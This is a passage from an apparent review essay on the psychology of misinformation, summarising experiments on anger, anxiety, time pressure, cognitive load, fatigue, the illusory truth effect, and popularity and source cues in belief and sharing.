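In her commentary *Social media* (2023), the psychologist Valerie Reyna explains that Epstein and colleagues' results favour distraction over the possibility that people adjusted their accuracy ratings to match what they had said they would share. She also points out that people's underlying ability was intact, because they did better with the same headlines when they had only accuracy to think about.

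The experiment didn't provoke any emotion, so a calm person could be distracted in the same way. It also provides no evidence about lasting damage. If deciding what to share gradually made people worse at recognising falsehoods, heavy users of social media should be worse at telling true claims from false ones, but *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* found no substantial relationship between Americans' social media use and this ability.

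### Anger, anxiety and the decision to share

Haoyang Jiang, Hongbo Yu, Shenyuan Guo and Xiaozhe Peng provoked anger and then measured sharing decisions in a study from China, "Moral anger accelerates misinformation sharing", published in *Cognition and Emotion*. Dolan (2026) describes the study's three experiments in *Feeling angry makes people more likely to share news from low-credibility sources*.

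In the first study, 223 people read 24 false headlines with labels showing how credible the source was. They were more willing to share headlines about severe wrongdoing, especially after rating how immoral the events were. In the second study, 116 students rated how angry or how disgusted a headline made them feel, or did a neutral task, before deciding whether to share it. Students who had focused on their anger were more willing than the others to share headlines from sources with low credibility. Focusing on disgust had no such effect, although outrage is usually described as a mixture of anger and disgust.

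However, people who ignore the source aren't always being careless. In the first experiment, people who had just rated a headline's accuracy also relied less on the credibility label, apparently because they were thinking about the content. The result for anger also conflicts with Bodenhausen's 1994 finding that angry readers paid *more* attention to who was making an argument. Bodenhausen measured persuasion and the Chinese study measured sharing, which could explain the difference. But a theory that anger simply makes people rely on cues would not predict both results.

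The third experiment is the closest test of whether anger makes people share without thinking. The researchers had 63 students write about a memory that made them intensely angry, then decide whether to share 36 true and false headlines. They analysed the decisions with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until they have enough to choose. Anger lowered how much evidence students needed, so they decided faster. It did not change how well they told true headlines from false ones.

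In the standard version of this model, people who settle for less evidence make more mistakes, even if their ability hasn't changed. Angry students could therefore have known enough to reject a false headline but decided before using that knowledge. This fits the standard account better than most of the evidence on belief does. But the sample was small, the anger came from the students' memories and not from the headlines, and nobody posted anything.

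#### Anxiety

Sun and Xie (2026), in *Do Heuristic Cues Affect Misinformation Sharing?*, combined 31 studies of five cues that might lead people to share misinformation. Anxiety had the strongest association with sharing.

| Cue | Average correlation with sharing misinformation |
|---|---|
| Feeling anxious | 0.34 |
| The claim fits what the person already believes | 0.25 |
| Other people have endorsed the claim | 0.13 |
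| The claim carries a fact-checking label | −0.12 |
| The claim comes from an authority | Not significant |

A correlation of 0.34 accounts for about 12% of the variation in sharing, which is large for this field. The five cues did not include anger, so the result doesn't show that anxiety matters more than anger.

The correlation is weaker evidence that anxiety affects sharing if many of the 31 studies relied on self-report surveys. In these surveys, the same person reports both how anxious they feel and how often they share doubtful claims. People who are frank about one may be frank about the other, and people who follow a crisis closely may be both more anxious and more active online. Either pattern would produce a correlation even if anxiety had no effect on sharing. Researchers can assign fact-checking labels at random more easily than anxiety, so comparing the two correlations directly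 could be misleading.

Even if anxiety increases sharing, it may not prevent reflection. A parent who reads that the local water supply is contaminated may think carefully, remain unsure, and still forward the message because a false alarm seems less harmful than a missed warning.

### Why people share what they might not believe

Researchers have three main explanations. The first is inattention, meaning that people would rather share accurate news but don't think about accuracy at the time. The results of Epstein and colleagues fit this explanation, as do field tests of reminders to consider accuracy. Lin, Garro and colleagues tested such reminders on Twitter in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* and reduced the probability of sharing low-quality content by 3.7% to 6.3%.

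People may instead share a claim to show loyalty or moral outrage, and care little whether it is true. McLoughlin and colleagues suggest that someone caught sharing a falsehood can say they only meant that it was "outrageous if true". Effron, Qiu and Shulman (2026), in *Moral Deliberation Reduces People's Intentions to Share Headlines*, emphasise that some people share claims they know are false. According to their supplemental information, British social media users who had recognised a political claim as false were still willing to share it in 17.5% of cases. Inattention can't easily explain those cases. Effron and colleagues also found that thinking about whether sharing was moral made people less willing to share fake news, even when the researchers had flagged it as false, and that the effect was larger when the news suited the person's politics.

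The remaining explanation is that people share out of habit, which rewards help to form. Likes on social media arrive unpredictably, and unpredictable rewards are good at creating habits. Someone who has often won approval for angry posts may come to share them automatically. *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* reports six experiments with 951 people in which social rewards and punishments depended on whether a post was true. Under these incentives, people shared a larger proportion of true information relative to false. This shows that rewards can change what people share, but people might respond to them deliberately rather than out of habit.

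These explanations make different predictions about what would reduce the sharing of false claims:

| Explanation | Reminding people about accuracy | Letting people share anonymously | Removing likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Large reduction | Little change | Little change |
| Showing loyalty or outrage | Little change | Large reduction | Little change, if their group can still see the post |
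| Habit and reward | Little change | Little change at first | Gradual reduction as the habit fades |

All three could be true of different people, or of the same person on different days. None of them requires emotion, but emotion could strengthen each one by distracting people, giving them something to express or triggering a habit. To find out which, researchers could make half the participants angry and then test each of these changes. If anger distracts people, reminders should help angry people more than calm ones. If it makes them want to condemn somebody, anonymity should make a bigger difference than reminders.

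Ranking algorithms complicate any test on a real platform. As McLoughlin and colleagues point out, an algorithm that promotes whatever gets a reaction may promote a false story because people are angry that it is false. The story would then reach more people even though those who reacted had judged it correctly.

### More reach, less credibility

Phillips and colleagues found that emotional wording usually made people believe false claims less, but posts with more negative language got more reposts. The same wording could therefore help an influence operator reach more readers while making those readers less likely to believe the claim.

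Suppose a neutral version of a false claim reaches 10,000 people and 30% of them believe it, so it convinces 3,000. An emotional version gets 12% more shares, which bring 12% more readers, but only 23% of them believe it. It reaches 11,200 people and convinces about 2,580. To convince 3,000, it would need roughly 30% more readers than the neutral version. These figures are illustrative, but 12% is the average increase in shares for one moral-emotional word, and the seven-point drop matches the largest fall in belief that Phillips and colleagues measured, assuming that a fall in belief ratings means an equal fall in the percentage of people who believe the claim.

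Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the operator's aim. An operator who wants voters to believe that a candidate committed a crime may do better with a sober report, even if fewer people share it. The emotional version may suit someone who wants Americans to be angry with each other, because people who share it to condemn it also spread the quarrel. The extra readers may mostly be people who already agree with the message, since moral-emotional language tends to spread furthest within political groups. An operator who measures success by counting shares would miss these effects, and could keep choosing angrier wording while fewer people believe the claim.

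## Do overload, haste and distraction make people worse at telling true from false?

According to the standard account, influence operators can also stop people from reflecting without provoking any emotion, by giving them more information than they can evaluate in the time available. But people use "overload" for several different conditions, and the evidence for each is different.

A firehose of falsehood might cause time pressure, memory load, an excess of items and fatigue all at once, but researchers have mostly studied these separately. Someone who glances at a headline while crossing the road has too little time to think about it. If they read it while trying to remember a phone number, their working memory is loaded. A person who opens an app and finds 300 new posts about an election has too many items to read. Someone who has followed a war every day for a year may be fatigued, even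 if there is only one post to read today.

### Too little time

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, tested the effect of haste alone. They showed 760 Americans 32 political headlines each, half true and half false, with a picture and a source as on Facebook. Participants earned five pence for every headline they judged correctly. One group had no time limit, while the other had six seconds per headline, with a countdown on the screen, and earned nothing for late answers. In a pilot study without a limit, the median answer took 6.9 seconds, so the six-second limit was tight but not extreme.

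People with a time limit judged 69.6% of headlines correctly, compared with 72.7% for people without one, or about one extra mistake in every 32 headlines. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity was lower (1.17 versus 1.44), but their response bias was about the same, with both groups leaning towards calling headlines false. So haste made people worse at telling true from false without making them more credulous, as we would expect if it interfered with checking.

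The time limit also didn't make people's judgments more partisan. People were more likely to believe headlines that favored their party, and this bias was the same with and without the limit. They were also much more likely to believe headlines they found familiar, but this tendency was slightly weaker under time pressure.

One result casts some doubt on the idea that reflection protects people. As in earlier research, participants who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling true from false, but time pressure did not significantly reduce their advantage. If they did better because they stopped to think, the six-second limit should have hurt their performance more than other people's. Perhaps they have better intuitions. However, the estimate is so imprecise that the limit could have removed more than half of their advantage without the effect being statistically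 significant.

A six-second limit shortens reading as well as thinking, but Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) limited only reading time in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*. For two weeks, 110 students at the University of Konstanz in Germany received three phone notifications a day, each triggered by a new story from BBC News or the German news service Tagesschau. The students saw the original text, an AI model's paraphrase, or a version with false information added by the model. In randomly chosen trials, the text vanished after seven seconds, and the student then had unlimited time to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5. In the others, the text stayed on the screen beside the questions.

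The researchers analysed 4,189 of these trials. Students rated false items 0.22 points higher when the text had vanished, but their ratings of true items hardly changed. The gap between their ratings of true and false items shrank by about a quarter.

This happened even though students had unlimited time to think afterwards. Seven seconds is little time to read a headline and up to three sentences of text, and students could not look back at it, so they may have missed or forgotten the detail that made an item false. Their later behaviour fits this explanation. After each rating they learned whether the item was false, and they were more likely to open the original version of a false story if they had read it under the seven-second limit. Haste may therefore do harm partly by leaving people with too little information to reflect on.

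The time limit had no detectable effect on whether students wanted to share an item, but they rarely wanted to share anything (7% of false items and 11% of true ones). Students also reported whether they were with other people, in a noisy place or distracted. Shevchenko and colleagues describe significant associations with traits such as digital literacy and dogmatism, but none with these surroundings. Most participants were young women at one university, so the results may not apply to everyone. But they read fresh news on their own phones during ordinary days, which is unusually realistic for this research.

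### A loaded working memory

Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich argue that reflective thinking depends on working memory. If they are right, people should find it harder to think reflectively when their working memory is occupied. Psychologists usually occupy it by giving people a second task.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues published the classic experiments in 1990 and 1993. Gilbert's theory was that people automatically believe any statement they understand (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018, *The Power of the Truth Bias*). In his theory, rejecting a statement is a separate, later step that takes effort. A person who is distracted at that moment never takes this step and goes on believing the statement, even if it was labelled false.

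In one of the 1993 experiments, people played a trial judge and read two crime reports that crawled across a screen. They knew that statements in black were true and those in red were false. The false statements made one crime sound worse and the other milder. While reading the false statements, half the participants also had to press a button whenever the digit 5 appeared below the text. These people misremembered more of the false statements as true, and the false statements influenced their judgements of the criminals more. They remembered the true statements as well as the other participants did.

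Later studies limit this theory in two ways. It would otherwise suggest that an operator could make people believe almost anything by keeping them busy. First, Tobias Richter and colleagues found in 2009 that people under load could still reject false statements if they already knew enough about the subject. For example, a distracted reader can still reject a claim that Paris is in Spain.

People also accept falsehoods when they are not distracted. In an experiment by Klaus Fiedler and colleagues, people saw the inside of a flat and then read true and false statements about it. Later they remembered seeing things that only the false statements had mentioned, whether or not they had been doing a distracting task.

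Pantazi and colleagues adapted the crime-report experiment for 74 students in Brussels, who listened to the reports through headphones. A man and a woman took turns reading, and the students knew which of them read the false statements. Half the students also had to count every form of the French verb *avoir* ("to have").

The false statements influenced students whether or not they were counting verbs. These statements made one criminal look worse and the other look better, and students judged the first more severely, by 0.48 standard deviations if they were counting and 0.57 if they were not. Counting worsened students' memory for every kind of statement, but it did not particularly make them remember false statements as true.

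A second experiment with 43 students, who read the reports on a screen as in Gilbert's version, gave much the same result. The bias also appeared in a third experiment, where the reports had as many false statements as true ones. In a fourth, the bias was much weaker when students saw the statements as a list instead of a story. Many experiments on belief use lists, so they may underestimate how readily people believe a falsehood inside a coherent story.

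These experiments are good evidence that statements people know are false can influence them even when nothing distracts them, but weaker evidence that distraction doesn't increase this influence. Pantazi and colleagues based part of their sample-size calculation on Gilbert's very large effect, so they could have missed a smaller one. In the second experiment, students got only 18% of the digit trials right, so some of them may have largely ignored the digits.

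The students also had to judge statements by a voice or a colour rather than by whether they were plausible. This was like trying to remember which rumours a fact-checker has debunked, whereas a voter who sees a new claim has to judge the claim itself.

#### Headlines under load

In *Fake news, fast and slow* (2020), Bago, Rand and Pennycook studied that kind of judgement by showing 1,012 people 16 political headlines each. About 600 of them judged each headline twice, as in Bago's puzzle experiments with Wim De Neys. They first answered within seven seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, then answered again without the deadline or the dots. The others judged each headline once, at their own pace.

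After thinking again, people believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones. The estimated odds that someone would call a false headline accurate fell by about a third. Seeing the headline twice can't fully explain this, because people who saw it only once, at their own pace, also did better than people giving hurried first answers. Having time to think did not change how much people favoured headlines that suited their party. In a preliminary test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines, people also told true from false better when they had time to think.

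Hurried first answers could have a lasting effect. When a headline was neutral or went against their politics, people who first answered in a hurry ended up less accurate than people who were never rushed. A voter who reacts to a post at once may still judge it less accurately on a second look than if they had taken their time from the start.

People faced the deadline and the dots together, so this experiment can't show which made the first answers worse. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, tested load without a deadline. They asked 634 people at Chilean universities, nearly all of them students, to judge 32 headlines about Covid-19. Participants had to remember a five-digit number while judging half the headlines; for the other half, they repeated the number before the headline appeared.

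| | With load | Without load |
|---|---|---|
| Digits remembered, out of five | 4.21 | 4.91 |
| Seconds taken to judge a headline | 8.68 | 7.98 |
| False headlines called true | 9.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.76 | 2.78 |

Participants found it harder to remember the number while judging a headline, and they took longer to answer. But they were not significantly more likely to believe false headlines (p = 0.11), and they were almost as good at telling true headlines from false ones. Based on the reported figures, load is unlikely to have raised belief in false headlines by more than about two percentage points.

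However, Puebla and colleagues warn that the headlines may have been too easy for load to make a difference. Each participant judged eight false headlines under load and, on average, believed fewer than one. By late 2023, when the study took place, most people had probably heard claims such as "COVID-19 vaccine may cause infertility" many times and had already made up their minds. Richter's findings support this explanation, since people don't need much working memory to reject something they already know is false.

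Participants could also compensate for the load by taking longer, and they took 0.7 seconds more on average. Load might therefore do more harm when people are also in a hurry. Researchers could test this by giving different groups a deadline, a memory task, both or neither, and using headlines that people often get wrong. For now, Sultan and colleagues' results suggest that the deadline explains at least part of the harm in the dot experiment.

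### Too many items

A flood of propaganda involves many messages, but researchers rarely vary how many items people see. Sultan and colleagues showed everyone 32 headlines, and Bago and colleagues showed everyone 16. *How many others have shared this?* (2022) showed everyone 120 posts in a simulated social media feed and varied whether they could see each post's likes and shares.

Much of the public discussion about the quantity of information drew instead on a computer model that Xiaoyan Qiu and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2017. Each simulated user had a feed that held a limited number of posts. At each step, a user either posted something new or passed on something from the feed, choosing high-quality posts more often. New posts pushed out old ones, so when users posted a lot, a good post could disappear before anyone passed it on. According to the paper, when the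 model used realistic levels of information and attention, low-quality posts were as likely to go viral as high-quality ones.

According to PBS, Filippo Menczer, who led the project, told reporters that individuals could still recognise good information but "the system as a whole" could not. So even this result was not about people losing the ability to think.

The journal retracted the paper in January 2019 at the authors' request, after they found a software bug and flawed data, as Masterson reports in *Fake news journal paper revealed as fake news*. The corrected results contradicted the published finding. Menczer told the journalist Stephanie Lee, in *A Viral Study About Fake News Was Just Retracted*, that limited attention still mattered, but in this model it did not seem enough by itself to explain why misinformation goes viral.

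*Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (2019) describes a later model in which users also prefer good information and have limited attention. In its simulations, manipulators did more damage by infiltrating a large enough part of the network than by making their posts more attention-grabbing or targeting influential users. If that is right, an operator needs many connections to real users as well as many posts. But in both models, the researchers decided in advance how simulated users would choose posts, so neither can show how a flood of posts affects a real person's judgement.

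Studies of real users show that people behave differently when they receive more information. *Friendship Paradox Redux* (2013) compared the third of Twitter users who received the most tweets with the third who received the fewest. Those who received the most seemed to notice a spreading link only when everyone around them already knew about it. *Quantifying Information Overload in Social Media and its Impact on Social Contagions* (2014) found that whether users forwarded information depended strongly on how fast they were receiving it. These results are about what people notice and forward, not whether they can tell if it is true.

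In *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic*, Rawa and Sienkiewicz (2026) tried to measure the truth of about 1.26 million posts from 40 Reddit communities. They used software to sort each week's posts into topics and label them true, false or unverified. Across all the communities combined, their measure of overload was correlated with the proportion of posts labelled false, but the results within individual communities were ambiguous.

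The study's main measure of overload was how evenly the posts were spread across topics. This doesn't measure how much any one person received, and thousands of posts on a single topic could overwhelm somebody. The true-or-false labels are also doubtful. They came from software trained on news and Twitter rumours, which labelled only about a quarter of posts true at the start of the pandemic. Many posts in such communities are presumably questions, jokes or personal stories that are neither true nor false. Both the topics and the labels changed as the pandemic went on, which could produce a correlation even if overload had no effect.

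The number of posts might matter only because having more of them leaves less time for each. In ten minutes, a person can give 60 posts ten seconds each, but 200 posts only three. If so, experiments on time pressure already cover the effect. But people online can also skip posts, stop reading or miss an important correction among the other posts. To test for these effects, researchers could place the same ten headlines in a feed of 20 or 200 posts and give people the same amount of time per post.

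### Long-term fatigue

Fatigue builds up over weeks or months, which is hard to reproduce in a single laboratory session, so researchers have mostly used surveys. Rawa and Sienkiewicz summarise two, conducted in Germany and Singapore. In one, people who felt overloaded were more tired of news and found it harder to process. The researchers linked this to avoiding news and believing misinformation about Covid-19. The other survey linked overload to psychological strain and a greater likelihood of sharing fake news.

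*Misidentification, Not Sharing* asked 506 people to rate true and false health posts. People who were more tired of social media found both true and false posts more credible and were more willing to share both. They were also worse at telling true posts from false ones, but the quality of what they were willing to share was not significantly different.

In this study, tired people were more accepting of both true and false posts. If it had included only false posts, tired people would have seemed especially vulnerable to misinformation. Fatigue might really have this effect, because believing a post takes less effort than questioning it. The result might also come from how people fill in questionnaires, as with the surveys of mood and anxiety.

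False beliefs could also cause the fatigue. Someone who believes that the tap water is poisoned and that hospitals are hiding it will probably find social media exhausting. Or heavy social media use could cause both, by tiring people out and showing them more false claims. Statistical adjustments can account only for differences that a survey has measured.

If fatigue makes people avoid the news, it might protect some of them, because they would see fewer false claims. But they would also see fewer corrections and fewer accurate reports. Researchers could test which effect matters more by paying randomly chosen people to follow much less news for several weeks and then comparing their beliefs with everyone else's.

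### How far does the laboratory resemble a flood?

Lack of time is the only kind of overload for which there is good causal evidence that it makes people worse at telling true from false. Memory load made people worse at judging headlines when they also had a deadline, but it had no detectable effect without one. Nobody has shown that the number of items people see or long-term fatigue causes them to misjudge what is true. The effect of haste is modest, and its importance outside the laboratory depends on how much false news people see.

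In Sultan and colleagues' experiment, half the headlines were false, and the time limit reduced accuracy by about three percentage points for true and false headlines alike. If a hurried person saw 1,000 headlines, of which only 50 were false, the same drop would lead them to reject about 29 more true headlines and believe one or two more false ones. In an ordinary feed, most of the mistakes added by haste might therefore be rejections of accurate news. However, two other studies, one by Bago and colleagues and one by Shevchenko and colleagues, found that haste mainly increased belief in false items. If that is the usual pattern, most of those 29 mistakes would not happen.

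Suppose an operator adds another 500 false headlines. Haste would make the person believe about 17 more of the 550 than they would with plenty of time. But if people believe a fifth of false headlines even without haste, this person would have believed 110 anyway. These figures are only illustrative, and they treat every headline as a separate claim. Still, they suggest that a flood could mislead people mainly by exposing them to more falsehoods, with haste adding a little.

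The experiments also differ from everyday information overload in ways that make it hard to say whether they overestimate or underestimate its effects. Participants had to judge every headline, whereas people on social media can ignore most of what they see. Social media sites also don't impose a countdown, as Sultan and colleagues acknowledge, so people can slow down if a post seems important enough. But participants knew that they were supposed to be accurate, and Sultan and colleagues paid them for accurate answers. Someone scrolling for fun has less reason to check, even with plenty of time. Allred and colleagues criticise such tests more generally because they lack real-world context and consequences.

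Remembering digits is probably the least realistic part of the experiments, because the digits have nothing to do with the headline, while propaganda competes with the truth on the same subject. Someone trying to follow the Russian explanations for the downing of flight MH17 had to remember several incompatible stories and compare the evidence for each. That could be much harder than remembering five digits, and the person might give up and decide that nobody can be trusted. In the experiments, time pressure and memory load left people's general readiness to believe headlines almost unchanged. But the headlines did not contradict one another, so the experiments could not show whether many rival explanations make people stop believing any of them.

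## How do repetition, popularity and source cues shape belief?

A calm person with plenty of time can still come to believe a false claim because they have seen it before, it looks popular or it seems to come from a reliable source. Influence operators can fake all three cues without making anyone angry or afraid.

### Why do repeated claims seem truer?

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people to rate 60 plausible but obscure statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared every time, and others only once. One false statement was that the capybara, a rodent, is the largest marsupial. People became more certain that the repeated statements were true, whether or not they were, while their ratings of the other statements did not change. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

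The usual explanation is that reading a statement once makes it easier to process the next time. The reader notices this ease, which psychologists call processing fluency, but not where it came from, and so takes it as a sign that the statement is true. Ease from other causes has the same effect. People judge a statement truer when its colours make it easier to read, according to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*. Weismueller, Harrigan and colleagues (2025) found in *Misinformation sharing and how to combat it* that ease of processing also helps explain why people share readable posts, and that misinformation on social media tends to be more readable than accurate information.

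This explanation resembles the theory that people use feelings as evidence, but the feeling is ease, not anger or fear. Some emotion may still be involved. In *The face of illusory truth*, Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues (2025) studied the facial muscles of 75 people and found that repeated statements produced emotional reactions, which predicted whether people would judge the statements true. But these reactions were small and very different from outrage.

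### How large is the effect?

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak results were missing, and corrected for this. The table gives the difference repetition made, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

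| Studies | Effect of repetition |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.37 (0.30 to 0.44) |
| Trivia and similar statements | 0.41 (0.33 to 0.48) |
| News headlines | 0.17 (0.01 to 0.34) |
| People first read the statements passively | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.60) |
| People first judged whether the statements were true | 0.10 (−0.03 to 0.23) |
| People received a sign that the statements were false | −0.18 (−0.33 to −0.03) |

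An effect of 0.17 is small. If ratings follow a bell curve, an average repeated headline would seem truer than about 57% of new headlines, compared with 50% if repetition did nothing. Repetition raised belief in true and false statements by similar amounts. In signal detection terms, it lowers people's threshold for believing whatever they have seen before, so it favours false claims only if they are repeated more than true ones.

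How people assess a claim when they first see it seems to matter most. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* found that repetition made headlines seem more accurate to people who had first rated them for interest, but not to people who had first rated them for truthfulness. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found the same pattern with advertising claims. However, Ye and colleagues cite evidence that this protection wears off after about two days. Someone scrolling through a feed is probably closer to the passive readers in the table.

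*An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect* found that giving people a second task can weaken the effect of repetition on belief, so an operator who floods people with messages might lose some of the benefit of repeating them.

*Older Americans are more vulnerable to prior exposure effects in news evaluation* is one of the more realistic tests of repetition, using real political headlines and national samples totalling 8,730 Americans around the 2018 midterm elections. Seeing a false headline once, about two weeks earlier, raised its average accuracy rating on a four-point scale from 2.04 to 2.09 among people aged 18 to 29, and from 1.83 to 1.98 among people aged 60 or over. Even after seeing the headline twice, the older group believed it less than the younger group. Whether a false headline suited people's party had about three times the effect that repetition had on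 the older group. But participants rated the headlines' accuracy on both occasions, which usually weakens the effect of repetition, so casual exposure might increase belief more.

#### Does more repetition keep working?

In most experiments, people see a statement only once or twice before rating it. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed 57 people obscure trivia up to 27 times in a session of about an hour. A week later, the participants rated how true each statement was, from 1 to 6.

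| Times shown before | Average truth rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 |
| 18 | 4.72 |
| 27 | 4.87 |

The first showing produced half of the total gain, and the differences between 9, 18 and 27 showings were not statistically significant. If repetition works the same way for political claims, an operator gains far more by showing a claim once to a new person than by showing it another 18 times to someone who has already seen it nine times.

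Repetition can also look like an attempt to persuade. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback that used a newspaper interview in which the speaker said up to seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers trust the speaker less, which reduced their belief in the claim. Spreading the repetition over many accounts might avoid this suspicion, which could be one reason the firehose of falsehood uses so many channels.

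### Do knowledge and politics protect people?

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who could later give the correct answer. For example, someone who knows that the cheetah is the fastest land animal may still find "The fastest land animal is the leopard" more plausible the second time. In the researchers' model, people consult their knowledge only when they aren't relying on how easy the statement feels to process.

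Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, extended this to fabricated political headlines that had circulated on Facebook. Seeing a headline once made it seem more accurate, both in the same session and a week later. This happened even when a label said fact-checkers disputed the story, and even when the story went against the reader's politics.

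They also tested whether repetition raises belief in absurd statements such as "The earth is a perfect square." In an experiment with 409 people, it did not do so significantly (p = 0.46). But the experiment included only four such statements, and Hassan and Barber cite a later study that did find an effect for highly implausible claims. Repetition probably still raises belief in absurd claims, but by less than it does for plausible ones.

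More recent studies suggest that repetition increases belief even in claims people have reasons to reject. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims* found the effect even among people who accept climate science, so motivated reasoning doesn't cancel it. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, tested 296 Americans with conspiracy theories and equally plausible false trivia. Repetition raised the average truth rating, on a scale from 1 to 6, from 2.83 to 2.91 for conspiracy theories and from 2.80 to 2.95 for trivia. Both averages stayed on the "false" side of the scale, so one repetition made people slightly less sure that the claims were false but did not persuade most of them that the claims were true.

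In *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025) collected 108,600 judgements over 33 days and found that repetition consistently influenced some people more than others. The average effect of repetition can therefore understate its influence on some people.

A higher rating also doesn't necessarily lead to a change in behaviour. People asked to rate a claim may rely on a feeling of ease that would otherwise have played no part in their decisions. *Illusory implications* argues that chance exposure to an idea can produce real beliefs, but the evidence on behaviour is less encouraging for influence operators. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, people who saw fake anti-vaccine headlines several times rated them as more accurate than people who saw them once (2.56 versus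 2.18), but the two groups' intentions to get vaccinated did not differ.

### Likes, shares and apparent majorities

Likes and shares suggest that many other people have already accepted a claim. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *What makes us (unwittingly) share climate misinformation online?* describes an experiment in which 320 people saw false posts about climate change, styled to look like they were on X. On a seven-point scale, average credibility was 3.45 for posts that didn't seem popular and 4.97 for posts that did. Willingness to share rose even more, from 3.13 to 4.94. Some participants said they would share a popular post they did not find credible.

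These differences are much larger than the usual effect of repetition, but they may overstate the influence of likes in ordinary life. Sun and Xie's meta-analysis found only a weak link between other people's endorsement and sharing misinformation. Also, all the climate posts were false, so popularity might raise belief in true posts just as much.

Operators can fake popularity cheaply with bots or paid commentators. If a hundred fake accounts make the same claim, readers see it repeatedly and it looks like the majority view.

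### Experts, cloned news sites and lost origins

In the same climate experiment, posts that seemed to come from an expert had an average credibility of 4.72, compared with 3.70 for other posts. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* found that people also considered statements truer when they seemed to come from a reliable news source than from a dubious one. Operators exploit this trust by cloning a real news outlet's site, including its name and design, so that readers trust a fabricated story as if the outlet had published it.

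People in those experiments found a statement truer if they had seen it before, whatever the source. They found it less true if they had seen a similar statement that conflicted with it. The first version of a story may therefore have an advantage, which would help propagandists who don't wait to check facts. But the effect of conflicting statements also suggests that Russia's rival explanations for the downing of flight MH17 would have undermined each other.

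Operators can also hide a claim's origin through information laundering. A false story starts on a disreputable site, other outlets repeat it, and better-known outlets then cite those outlets. In a 1992 experiment described by Pennycook and colleagues, Begg and colleagues attributed statements to men and women, then told participants that all the men, or all the women, were lying. Repeated statements seemed truer than new ones even when participants knew that the source was inaccurate.

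However, in the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, signs that a source was unreliable usually weakened the effect of repetition considerably. The difference may depend on whether people remember the source when they judge the claim. Laundering would remove this protection, because readers can't discount a source they never saw. This is an inference from memory experiments, and none of them followed a claim from outlet to outlet.

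### Does finding a trigger show that it worked?

Researchers have looked for these cues in real propaganda. *Engineering Belief* (Wilbur, 2025) scored articles from EUvsDisinfo, a European Union database of pro-Kremlin disinformation, for signs of ten cognitive biases. About 36% had strong signs of what the study calls repetition bias. *Blurring the Source* (Wilbur, 2026) examined 200 texts from the same database for features that might make readers lose track of where a claim came from. One article about gas supplies attributed its argument to "analysts cited by leading European energy media" without naming any. About 56% of the texts had moderate or strong signs of this blurring, and the other 44% identified their sources clearly.

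These studies describe the texts but do not measure their effect on readers. The abstract of *Engineering Belief* says that repetition, emotional tone and ambiguity "consistently increase perceived credibility", although the study did not ask any readers what they found credible. Wilbur acknowledges this, and defines "persuasive power" as the presence of several bias triggers in a text. Under that definition, a text with more triggers counts as more persuasive even if it convinces no one.

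It is also unclear whether the features are specific to propaganda. Wilbur selected articles partly because their framing or attribution could be coded, and did not compare them with ordinary journalism. Reputable newspapers also quote unnamed experts and repeat their main point in the headline and opening paragraph.

Better coding would solve only part of the problem. *BAIT* (2026), which tests whether AI models can find bias triggers in news, tells its human annotators to count repetition of the same claim but not repetition of a topic. Three sentences saying that a tax will devastate small businesses would count, while several different facts about the tax would not. Such coding can show that an article repeats a claim, but not whether the repetition makes readers believe it more.

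To measure the effect of repetition, researchers could show some readers a Kremlin-aligned article and others the same article without the repetition, then compare their beliefs a week later. Koch and Zerback's microcredit study used a similar design and had mixed results, which is a good reason not to assume what the effect would be.

### When are these shortcuts reasonable?

Familiarity is often a good guide to truth. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes the argument that a question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so people are likely to hear the true answer more often than any single false one. For example, most people have heard that Paris is the capital of France far more often than they have heard that Lyon is. People may learn from experience to treat familiarity as a sign of truth, and they can apparently unlearn it. Ye and colleagues cite research in which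 repetition made statements seem *less* true after participants had learned to associate ease of processing with falsehood.

Agreement between sources can be even better evidence, as long as the sources are independent. Suppose a reader thinks a rumour has a 20% chance of being true, and that any outlet is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each independent report triples the odds, which start at 1 to 4. The probability rises to 43% after one report, 69% after two and 87% after three. But if the second and third outlets copied the first, their reports add no evidence, and the probability stays at 43%.

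A reader who reaches 87% in that situation may have reasoned carefully but wrongly assumed that the outlets were independent, which an operator had worked to make them believe. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of Operation Fortitude, in which the Allies used dummy landing craft, fake radio messages and false reports from double agents to mislead German commanders about where the June 1944 landings would take place. A German analyst who checked one source against another would have found that they agreed.

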